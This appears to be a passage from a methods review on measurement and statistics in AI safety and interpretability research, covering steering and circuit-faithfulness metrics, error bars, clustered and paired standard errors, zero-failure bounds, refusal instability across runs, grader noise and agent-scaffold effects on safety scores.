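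Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and to 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

- signal-to-noise ratio = (length of steering vector)² / (total variance of trait activations + total variance of other activations)

The correlation between how well activations were separated and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model, and it persisted after adjusting for differences between datasets or between layers. This is good evidence that steering has a larger average effect when activations are well separated.

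This result is weaker evidence about reliability. Bhattarai and Alhanai describe steerability as capturing "how reliably" a stronger push moves the model toward the trait, but they score it with Tan and colleagues' slope, which measures the average size of the effect. Vectors A and B have the same average but differ greatly in reliability. Bhattarai and Alhanai's predictor may well track reliability too, since Braun and colleagues found that a closely related measure did so in Llama-2. To test this, Bhattarai and Alhanai would need to correlate their predictor with the share of prompts that move the wrong way.

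### Two ways to average a ratio

Another line of research tries to find the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers call such a part a circuit. If they could find the circuit behind refusals, for instance, developers might be able to check it or adjust it. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it, usually by replacing the other activations with ones that carry no information about the task, and see how much of the logit gap survives. This share is the circuit's faithfulness:

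- faithfulness on one prompt = gap with only the circuit / gap with the full model

A faithfulness score of 100% means the circuit reproduces the full model's logit gap. The whole model also scores 100% on any task, because nothing is disabled. The score is therefore informative only alongside the size of the circuit.

With many prompts, a researcher can average the gaps and then divide, or divide on each prompt and then average. Suppose the full model's gaps on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 1:

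- ratio of means = (3 + 3 + 1) / (4 + 4 + 0.1) = 7 / 8.1 = 86%
- mean of ratios = (75% + 75% + 1,000%) / 3 = 383%

On the third prompt the circuit is off by only 0.9 logits, less than on either of the others. But the full model gives the two answers nearly equal logits, so dividing by its gap of 0.1 produces a ratio of 1,000%.

The two results differ because they weight the prompts differently. The mean of ratios gives each prompt a third of the weight. The ratio of means weights each prompt by the full model's gap, so the first two get 49.4% each and the third gets 1.2%. In general:

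- ratio of means = mean of ratios + (covariance of the ratio and the full-model gap) / (mean full-model gap)

When prompts with small gaps tend to have large ratios, as in this example, the covariance is negative and the ratio of means is lower than the mean of ratios.

The mean of ratios is also unstable. If the full model's third gap were −0.1 instead of +0.1, the third ratio would be −1,000% and the mean of ratios would fall from 383% to −283%. The ratio of means would rise only from 86% to 89%. The median of the three ratios is 75% in both cases.

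Steering research has a version of the same problem. Tan and colleagues measure how well a steering vector transfers to a different style of prompt using relative steerability, which is the vector's slope on that style divided by the slope of a vector built from that style. When a trait hardly responds to steering, the denominator is close to zero, so the ratio can be large even if neither vector does much. For example, slopes of 0.3 and 0.05 would give a relative steerability of 600%.

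### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known dispute over these averages concerns a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model. The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the logit gap is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The team that proposed the circuit disabled the rest of the model by replacing its activations with averages from similar sentences that used three different names, so that no repeated name indicated the answer. They used the ratio of means and reported a faithfulness of 87%.

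Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined this result. When they calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages, the score was substantially higher. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 points. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that very high and very low scores may cancel out.

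Several choices besides the order of averaging changed the score. Disabling connections between components instead of whole components raised it, as did using more sentences to compute the average activations or choosing sentences that name the giver first. The test closest to the original team's hypothesis had a median well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The 87% figure is therefore correct for one way of running the test, and Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely.

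Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replied that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They used automated methods to find new circuits for three tasks, including the indirect-object one, and scored each circuit by its unfaithfulness:

- unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's effect / full model's effect|

Here an effect is the change in the model's preference when a prompt that calls for one answer replaces a prompt that doesn't. The paper's main example is subject-verb agreement, where a plural noun should lead to a plural verb. For that task, the paper measures gaps in probability instead of logits. Most samples had an unfaithfulness close to 0, but one reached about 20, even though each sample had its own circuit.

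The worst scores came from samples on which the full model's effect was close to zero. Wu and colleagues then left out the division and looked at the difference between the circuit's output and the model's. That difference tended to be smaller on the samples with small effects, so a very poor ratio didn't mean that the circuit's output was far from the model's.

The trends mostly held when the analysis was repeated on two models with many sentence patterns and circuit sizes, although many of the individual correlations were not statistically significant. The analysis of plain differences excluded samples in the top 30% of each pattern's range of effects, because the trend could reverse there on one of the tasks.

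Their worst sample also shows that a single ratio can mean little. Adding more of the model to a circuit should generally bring it closer to the full model, but on this sample unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 as the circuit grew.

Division by a small number only partly explains why a circuit's percentage error is larger on samples with small effects. Wu and colleagues found that when a model's overall effect is larger, most of the increase comes from its most important connections, while the minor ones contribute about as much as before. The minor connections therefore make up a larger share of a small effect, so a circuit that leaves them out misses a larger percentage of it. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the researcher wants the circuit to match the model closely in logits or in percentage terms.

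For a whole dataset, Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means for two reasons. The usual methods for finding circuits also add up importance scores over all the samples, so the ratio of means tests what those methods are designed to find. It is also less sensitive to samples with small effects.

### What the reply settles

The reply convincingly explains scores in the tens of thousands of percent. If the circuit's gap is 3 and the score is 20,000%, the full model's gap must be 0.015, so the full model gave the right name a probability of 50.4% and the other name 49.6%. Such a prompt is not a good reason to reject a circuit. The case for using the ratio of means instead of the mean of ratios is also strong, since a single prompt where the full model's gap is close to zero can change the mean of ratios by hundreds of percentage points.

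Wu and colleagues' argument about small denominators doesn't fully answer Miller and colleagues' concern about individual prompts. A few extreme values can't widen the middle half of a distribution, so the 50-point range needs another explanation, or at least evidence that small gaps are common enough to cause it. Wu and colleagues also tested circuits they had found themselves, not the original indirect-object circuit. Their argument also doesn't apply to the other choices that changed the score, such as whether to disable components or connections.

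The ratio of means can also conceal large errors of opposite sign. If the full model's gaps are 4 and 4 and the circuit's are 8 and 0, the ratio of means is 100%, although the circuit is off by 4 logits on both prompts. The mean of ratios is 100% too. A version that adds up the sizes of the errors avoids the problem:

- relative error = sum of |circuit gap − full-model gap| / sum of |full-model gap|

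For this circuit the relative error is 100%, the same as for a circuit that always gives a gap of zero. For the earlier example with gaps of 4, 4 and 0.1, it is 2.9 / 8.1, or 36%. Like the ratio of means, this measure isn't distorted by one tiny denominator, but unlike that ratio, it doesn't let positive and negative errors cancel.

Wu and colleagues' own results give another reason to look beyond the average. They found that a model often uses different circuits for different sentence patterns, even when a person would call the task the same. In one test, they applied the circuit for a sentence beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" to one beginning "The teachers the parent". The full model preferred a plural verb in the second sentence by 12 percentage points, and that sentence's own circuit preferred it by 7. The borrowed circuit preferred a singular verb by 22 points.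 The two circuits shared only about 13% of their combined connections. This is one chosen pair, but it shows that a circuit can fail badly on another sentence for the same task, and an average over many patterns might hide such a failure.

The weight that prompts with small logit gaps deserve also depends on the purpose of the research. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 usually finds the indirect object can reasonably give them little weight. But someone studying why a model sometimes complies with harmful requests may care most about the requests it almost refused, and the ratio of means gives those very little weight.

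### What to print beside the mean

A mean logit gap needs only a few more numbers, and a researcher who has saved the gap for each prompt can calculate them without running the model again:

- the share of prompts that moved in the intended direction
- the median change, with the 10th and 90th percentiles
- the number of prompts whose answer changed, counted separately in each direction
- for any ratio, the order of averaging and the mean of the denominator

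The share of logit gaps that moved as intended would have exposed the problem with vector A immediately, and the percentiles show whether the moves in the wrong direction are large or trivial. Changes in answers can also cancel out, so they need to be counted in each direction. If steering turns 100 refusals into compliance and 100 compliant answers into refusals, the refusal rate stays the same even though 200 answers have changed. These counts cover only choices between the two options in the question, so claims about the model's free-form writing need a separate test.

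*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering with a reference method that copies in activations from a run where the model had correct examples to follow. The score is the mean change from steering divided by the mean change from the reference method. The paper prints the formula, so readers can see that the score is a ratio of means, and gives a 95% interval based on 64 prompts per model. It also reports that the reference method produced the intended answer on all 64 prompts, so the denominator represents a real change in behaviour.

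Shih and colleagues also report the denominators of their normalised scores. Steering scored 0.54 in a Qwen model and 0.82 in a Llama model, but the reference method had raised the gap by 4.41 in Qwen and only 2.64 in Llama. Steering therefore raised the gap by about 2.4 in Qwen and 2.2 in Llama, whereas a reader with only the normalised scores would have thought that it had the larger effect in Llama. Neither comparison ranks the models fairly, because they were doing different tasks. The paper could also report the share of the 64 prompts that steering moved as intended, because a score of 0.54 could mean about half the reference gain on every prompt or the full gain on about half of them.

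## Missing and wrong error bars

Every number in the earlier sections would change slightly if the evaluators repeated the test. The size of the change would depend on whether they wrote new test items, reran the same items or switched to another grader. An error bar covers only some of these changes, and many papers either don't specify which ones or don't include an error bar.

### Where the variation comes from

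| What varies | How to measure it | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | From the spread of scores between items | "The model refuses requests of this kind" |
| Repeated runs | Run the same items again | "The model refuses this particular request" |
| Grader | Grade the same outputs again, or compare with human labels | Any claim that rests on an automated grader |
| Prompt or agent setup | Repeat the test with other reasonable prompts and agent programs | "The model is safe in use" |
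| Training seed | Train the model again from a different random start | "This training method makes models safer" |

Most tests run each item once. The spread of the scores then reflects both the choice of items and the luck of each answer, so an ordinary standard error covers both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for a test with *n* items and *K* runs of each:

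- variance of the mean score = (variance between items + average variance between runs of one item / *K*) / *n*

Extra runs per item shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

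A common mistake is to count repeated runs of the same item as separate items. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests ten times each, and the model complies 10% of the time. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points. But if the model always responds to a given request the same way, there are only 200 independent observations, and the standard error is 2.1 points. Averaging the ten answers to each request, and then computing the standard error from the 200 averages, gives the right figure whether or not the model's answers to the same request are correlated.

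Readers can make the opposite mistake with a standard deviation across whole runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results from three runs of each benchmark with the same prompts and graders. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point, which the report correctly labels as run-to-run variance. It would be wrong to read this as the precision of the scores, because one of the benchmarks has only 100 questions, and a 60% score on it has an ordinary standard error of 4.9 points. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the run-to-run variation. If the run scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

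Run-to-run variation is larger for agents, because one early difference can change everything the agent does afterwards. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. They warn that published improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

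*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point gain on these tasks takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Both figures fit the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points:

- runs per system = 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / gain)²

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Even that many may be too few, because the formula assumes that runs vary independently. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the simple formula for a rate predicts, especially with agents. A slow server could cause this by spoiling many tasks in the same run.

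### Three meanings of "±"

Suppose a model gets 80% of 200 items right. A paper could print that result in three ways:

- 80% ± 40 points, using the standard deviation of the item scores
- 80% ± 2.8 points, using the standard error, which is 40 / √200
- 80% ± 5.5 points, using the 95% confidence interval, which is 1.96 × 2.8 on each side

Error bars can correctly show a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, but a reader who mistakes one for another could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Readers most often confuse standard errors with confidence intervals. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies usually draw bars one standard error long on each side. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to do so.

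Error bar labels are often missing or vague. Arawjo quotes a label from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which gives no confidence level. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by recomputing the score on many random resamples of the data. If Anthropic resampled only the attempts at each problem, as the label suggests, the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. A conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes questions for authors about which factors the error bars capture and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

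### Rates and clustered items

For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent items, the usual formulas are:

- standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)
- 95% interval = *p* ± 1.96 × standard error

Items often aren't independent. A test may ask several questions about one passage, or put the same harmful request into many jailbreak templates. If a model does well on one item in such a cluster, it will probably do well on the others, so each extra item adds less information. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

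- clustered standard error = √(sum over clusters of (sum of (item score − mean score) in the cluster)²) / *n*

A cluster adds a lot to the clustered standard error when its deviations all have the same sign, but little when positive and negative deviations cancel. Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised it by only 10%.

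A shortcut shows why the correction varies so much. If every cluster has *m* items, and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster:

- clustered standard error ≈ ordinary standard error × √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. The table shows what happened when Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates:

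| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | How often the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula uses only the number of problems. With ρ at about 0.74, 100 problems from ten templates carry about as much information as 13 independent problems.

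The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu resampled whole templates, which works on the same principle, and with ten templates the 95% interval contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, where the clusters are code repositories, the interval contained the true score 53% of the time for 40 tasks from two repositories and 0% of the time for 40 tasks from one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

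Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results and using the shortcut formula to widen the ordinary interval. For the average success rate, this brought coverage on the clustered tests back to 93–98%. It worked less well when the score was whether the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, with coverage of only 76% for ten templates.

Clustering doesn't always matter this much. The correlation within a repository was about 0.04, so taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

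### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose models A and B both answer the same 200 items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 154 | 14 |
| A wrong | 6 | 26 |

A scores 84% and B scores 80%. The unpaired standard error treats the two scores as if they came from different items:

- unpaired standard error = √(SE of A² + SE of B²) = √(2.59² + 2.83²) = 3.8 points

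The paired version uses the difference on each item, which is +1 on the 14 items that only A got right, −1 on the 6 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 180:

- paired standard error = √([(14 + 6)/200 − ((14 − 6)/200)²] / 200) = 2.2 points

The 95% interval for the 4-point difference is −3.5 to 11.5 points unpaired and −0.3 to 8.3 points paired. Pairing narrows the interval because mostly the same items are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels when you subtract one score from the other.

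Both intervals include zero. Flipping a fair coin 20 times gives a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time, so the split is weak evidence that A is better. With the same pattern of answers, the paired analysis would need about 480 shared items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference, while the unpaired analysis would need about 1,440.

Checking whether two error bars overlap is worse than either analysis. Here the models' separate 95% intervals overlap unless the gap exceeds 10.6 points, but the paired interval excludes zero once the gap exceeds about 4.3. Overlapping intervals therefore do not prove that two models are equally good.

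A reader can't calculate the paired standard error from the two accuracies alone. With scores of 84% and 80% on 200 shared items, it could be anywhere from 1.4 points (if A got right everything that B did) to 4.2 points (if they never failed on the same item). The paper has to publish the per-item results, or at least the number of items that only A got right and the number that only B got right, here 14 and 6.

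Repeated runs let a paired comparison detect smaller gaps between models. Miller calculates that on a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, a paired comparison could reliably detect a gap of about 13 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. Miller assumes a particular spread of question difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, and an evaluator would want to replace these assumptions with estimates from earlier data.

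### No failures in 50 runs

The usual interval is useless when a model fails in none of its runs or in all of them. If a model has no failures in 50 runs, for example, *p* is 0, so the standard error is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean record surprising. A model with a failure rate of *f* gets through *n* independent runs without failing with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

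- upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* for large *n*

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

An evaluator needs 59 runs without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. If every run uses the same request, the claim covers only that request. To bound the average failure rate across similar requests, the evaluator needs to use a different request for each run.

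The usual interval is also unreliable when there are a few failures. With one, two or three failures in 50 runs, it includes impossible negative rates. The table compares it with three alternatives:

| Method | 95% interval, 0 failures in 50 | 95% interval, 2 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | −1.4% to 9.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
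| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.05% to 7.0% | 1.2% to 13.5% |

The upper limits for zero failures are higher than 5.8% because these intervals are two-sided, which leaves only 2.5% for the upper end.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to test methods of computing error bars. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual formula when there are many items. They drew 100 true success rates at random, simulated 200 tests for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items and less often at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals tended to be wider than necessary.

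The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over true rates from 0 to 100%. It is much larger near the ends of the range, where many safety results lie. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, 37% of 100-item tests will produce no failures and an interval of zero width, so the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered items, comparisons between models and F1. In small tests of all three, the usual methods gave intervals that were too narrow, even in their clustered and paired versions. The Bayesian methods came closest to 95% coverage, but the simulations favoured them, because the Bayesian calculations mostly assumed the same distribution of true rates that generated the data. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

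A Wilson interval can also give error bars for F1. F1 doesn't use true negatives, so it depends only on the proportion *J* = TP / (TP + FP + FN), and F1 = 2*J* / (1 + *J*). For the monitor with 1,000 transcripts, *J* is 30/69, with a Wilson interval of 32% to 55%. Converting both ends gives an interval of 49% to 71% for F1, around the reported 60.6%.

Miller recommends the formulas that Bowyer and colleagues reject, but he assumes a large number of questions and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000, a size at which the methods mostly agree. Many safety tests are far smaller. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common sets of harmful prompts have 100 to 500 items and that some papers use as few as 40. An attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts has a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute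 as the usual one and works at any size, so there is little reason to use the usual one for a single rate.

### Refusals that change from run to run

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request once may comply the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A grading model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label.

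A single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority label from all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Agreement with the majority of five runs at the same temperature fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1.

Larsen concludes that single-run tests are too unreliable for safety evaluation, and warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about a model. The warning is fair for individual requests, but the overall refusal rate varies much less between runs because many of the changes cancel. If single answers differ from the majority about 10% of the time, the refusal rate would have a standard deviation of at most about 1.1 points across independent runs of 876 requests. The ordinary standard error, which is 1.3 points at Llama's refusal rate of 83%, already includes this variation. One run is therefore enough to estimate the overall rate, provided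 the evaluator reports the error bar.

The majority label also hides how much a model's answers to the same request vary. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partly compliant answers and 8 fully compliant ones, which no single label describes well. The compliance rate for each request is more useful, especially since an attacker can keep trying. If a model complies 5% of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

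Instability also varied by subject. Larsen classed 89% of the 112 copyright requests as unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The self-harm result is encouraging but rests on few requests. By the formula for samples with no observed cases, up to 18% of similar requests could be unstable.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's answers steadier, but Miller advises against doing this just to shrink error bars. It changes the model's behaviour, so the result may not apply to the model as people use it. It can also increase the variation between items. For example, a model that answers one item correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time at temperature 1 will always get the first right and the second wrong at temperature 0.

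*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared shallow and deep testing on about 225 prompts and four models. With three answers per prompt, 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs had no failures. Broadwater then collected between 20 and 100 answers per prompt, depending on the temperature, and found that the failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores could differ by up to a factor of two.

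Three runs without a failure are very weak evidence about a prompt's failure rate, since the upper bound is still 63%. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures is 86% in three runs and less than 1% in 100 runs. Running each prompt many times is therefore the right way to find prompts that fail occasionally.

Broadwater also reports that the measured failure rate rose with the number of answers, and concludes that shallow tests systematically underestimate risk. Taking more samples doesn't by itself support that conclusion, because the expected failure rate is the same with three answers as with 100. Only the share of prompts with at least one failure should rise. The increase could be due to chance in the early samples or to a difference in how the two stages counted failures. The twofold gap between models should also be interpreted with care, because the benchmark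 scores used a three-level scale and the deep test used a simple failure rate.

### Graders and agent setups

Rerunning a test usually means regrading it, so the grader's inconsistency adds to the run-to-run variation. Larsen separated the grader's inconsistency from the model's by looking at requests for which a model gave exactly the same answer five times. Qwen 2.5 7B had 154 such requests, and the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to the identical answers on 9 of them. The grader therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature 0.

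Two graders can also differ consistently. When Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of the requests got more than one label, compared with 27% when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the grader. A mistake that a grader makes every time adds no variation, so finding it requires comparing the grader's labels with human labels, not repeating the test.

Small differences in setup can affect results more than the choice of items. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable versions of the code. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on details such as the chat template and numerical precision, and fell to 47% without a system message. An error bar calculated from any one version would not include this variation.

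The program around the model is also part of the setup. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of agent program, with 60,112 scored answers. Two of the programs changed the average safety score by less than 1 point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model and then combines their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

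That narrow interval applies to the average over these models and benchmarks, but individual models varied widely. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average is of little use to someone deploying either model.

Gringras traced part of the effect to question format. Map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the question on. In a separate experiment, removing the options raised safety scores by 4.8 points on BBQ and 19.6 points on sycophancy. The two formats needed different graders, so these gaps reflect the whole procedure and not just the model's behaviour.

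Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined score from the four benchmarks would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The wide interval shows that four benchmarks and six models aren't enough to tell whether combined safety scores are reliable. Readers given only the 0.25 might have concluded that such scores are unreliable.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in five coding-agent programs, for 51 combinations in total. The choice of program affected the safety of strong models more than that of weak ones, which tended to do badly whichever program they ran in. Nobody chooses agent programs at random, so a standard error across them would mean little. Listing the result for each program is clearer.

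### When the claim is about a training method

Training seeds matter when a paper claims that a method works, because anyone who uses the method will train a new model. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained models to detect false statements in chatbot answers. They trained 59 models for each of 36 combinations of base model and amount of training data, changing only the random seed within each combination.

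With one combination, RoBERTa-large trained on 2,000 examples, most runs reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. But about one run in five fell below the required level, and several scored close to chance. The mean lay between the two groups, where almost no run scored. More runs would narrow the confidence interval around that mean, but the interval would not show how often training fails.

Reporting the usual three seeds would often miss the problem. If one run in five fails, all three runs will succeed 51% of the time. Choi and colleagues instead recommend reporting the number of failed runs and an upper bound on the failure rate. They chose 59 runs, the smallest number that can show a failure rate below 5%, and it can do so only if every run succeeds.

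Someone who downloads a finished guard model doesn't need this error bar. They will use that one model, and they can test it directly.

### Correlations across a few models

The sample size for a correlation between two benchmarks is the number of models, so thousands of test items can't make up for having only seven models. The apparent trade-off between recognising benign agent records and avoiding harmful tasks, described in the first section, disappeared when Wang and colleagues increased the number of models from seven to 18.

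An approximate 95% interval would have shown how little the seven-model correlation meant:

| Models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.64 | −0.94 to +0.22 |
| 18 | +0.02 | −0.45 to +0.48 |

The larger sample removes the evidence for a trade-off, but the second interval is also wide, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. Leaving out all of one company's models gave results from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the company.

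An interval can also be too narrow if the models aren't a random sample. In the same study, the correlation between general knowledge and recognising benign records was 0.85 across the first nine models. The same formula gives an interval of 0.43 to 0.97, which looks like strong evidence of a relationship, but the correlation was 0.16 with 20 models. The first nine may have been an unusual group. Models from one company also tend to resemble each other, so nine models can amount to fewer than nine independent observations.

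Wang and colleagues also point out that their resampling leaves out rerun variation, since they ran each model once per benchmark.

### The case for leaving error bars off a fixed test

Some evaluators argue that error bars don't apply to their results, because a benchmark is a fixed list of questions and they ran all of them rather than a sample.

The argument is right about claims of benchmark accuracy. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and the two need different error bars. As the trade publication ExecutiveGov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. Statisticians express this by multiplying the item variance by 1 − *n*/*N*, where *n* is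 the number of items in the test and *N* is the number in the whole population. If the test includes every item, *n* = *N* and the adjusted variance is zero.

A result needs no item error bar when the tested items are the only ones of interest. For example, a company might check whether a new version of its model still fails on 60 requests that caused trouble before. If the new version fails on nine, the company can report that count without an item error bar.

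Scores can vary between runs even when the test is fixed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same 500 tasks each time, and their scores varied by several points. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't eliminate this variation. In Larsen's tests at that setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same answer on all five runs for 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. A score on a fixed test therefore still needs an error bar for variation between runs, unless the evaluator only claims to describe one set of recorded answers.

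Most safety papers also make claims that go beyond the items they tested. When a paper concludes that a model resists prompt injection, readers will take it to mean attacks in general, not just the 300 in the test. In the comparison between A and B, A got eight more of the 200 items right, but the paired interval of −0.3 to 8.3 points includes zero, so it is uncertain whether A would do better on another 200.

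The defenders have a point about the assumption behind item error bars. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary set, but test authors usually write or select them for a purpose. If they chose unusually easy attacks, the score will be too favourable, and an error bar calculated from those attacks won't include the bias. The item error bar is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

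## How often these errors occur and how often they changed a conclusion

How common these errors are depends on what counts as an error. A paper can omit information that readers need, print a wrong or degenerate number, report a ranking that changes on re-analysis, or reach a conclusion that later turns out to be wrong. Researchers have measured omissions several times and found that most papers omit something. They have also counted wrong numbers in AI papers generally, and unstable rankings on a few benchmarks. Nobody seems to have counted reversed conclusions in AI safety papers.

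### Missing information

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers came from a pool of 46,114 articles from six major AI conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed the pool to 2,189 articles, and GPT-4o mini narrowed it to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then selected the final 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each one.

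The 16.0% figure is approximate. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where random answers score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. For a yes/no question, that means they gave the same answer on about 76% of papers. The average covers 30 questions, and agreement on this one may have been higher, because spotting an error bar is probably easier than answering most of the others. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment, so the figure for safety benchmarks could be higher or lower.

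Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked at safety directly. They reviewed 210 benchmarks under a broad definition of AI safety, which covers any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems:

- 79% (166) used a pass/fail rate as their main or only metric
- 89% (186) tested models on fixed data
- 94% (198) acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer
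- 17% (36) distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those 36 gave a principled reason for the levels

The 94% is compatible with the 16.0%, because a sentence admitting that no test can guarantee safety counts as acknowledging uncertainty. Yu and colleagues add that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval. For example, AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, reports an 89% refusal rate without one. If a paper gives the number of items and the items are independent, a reader can calculate a Wilson interval from the reported rate.

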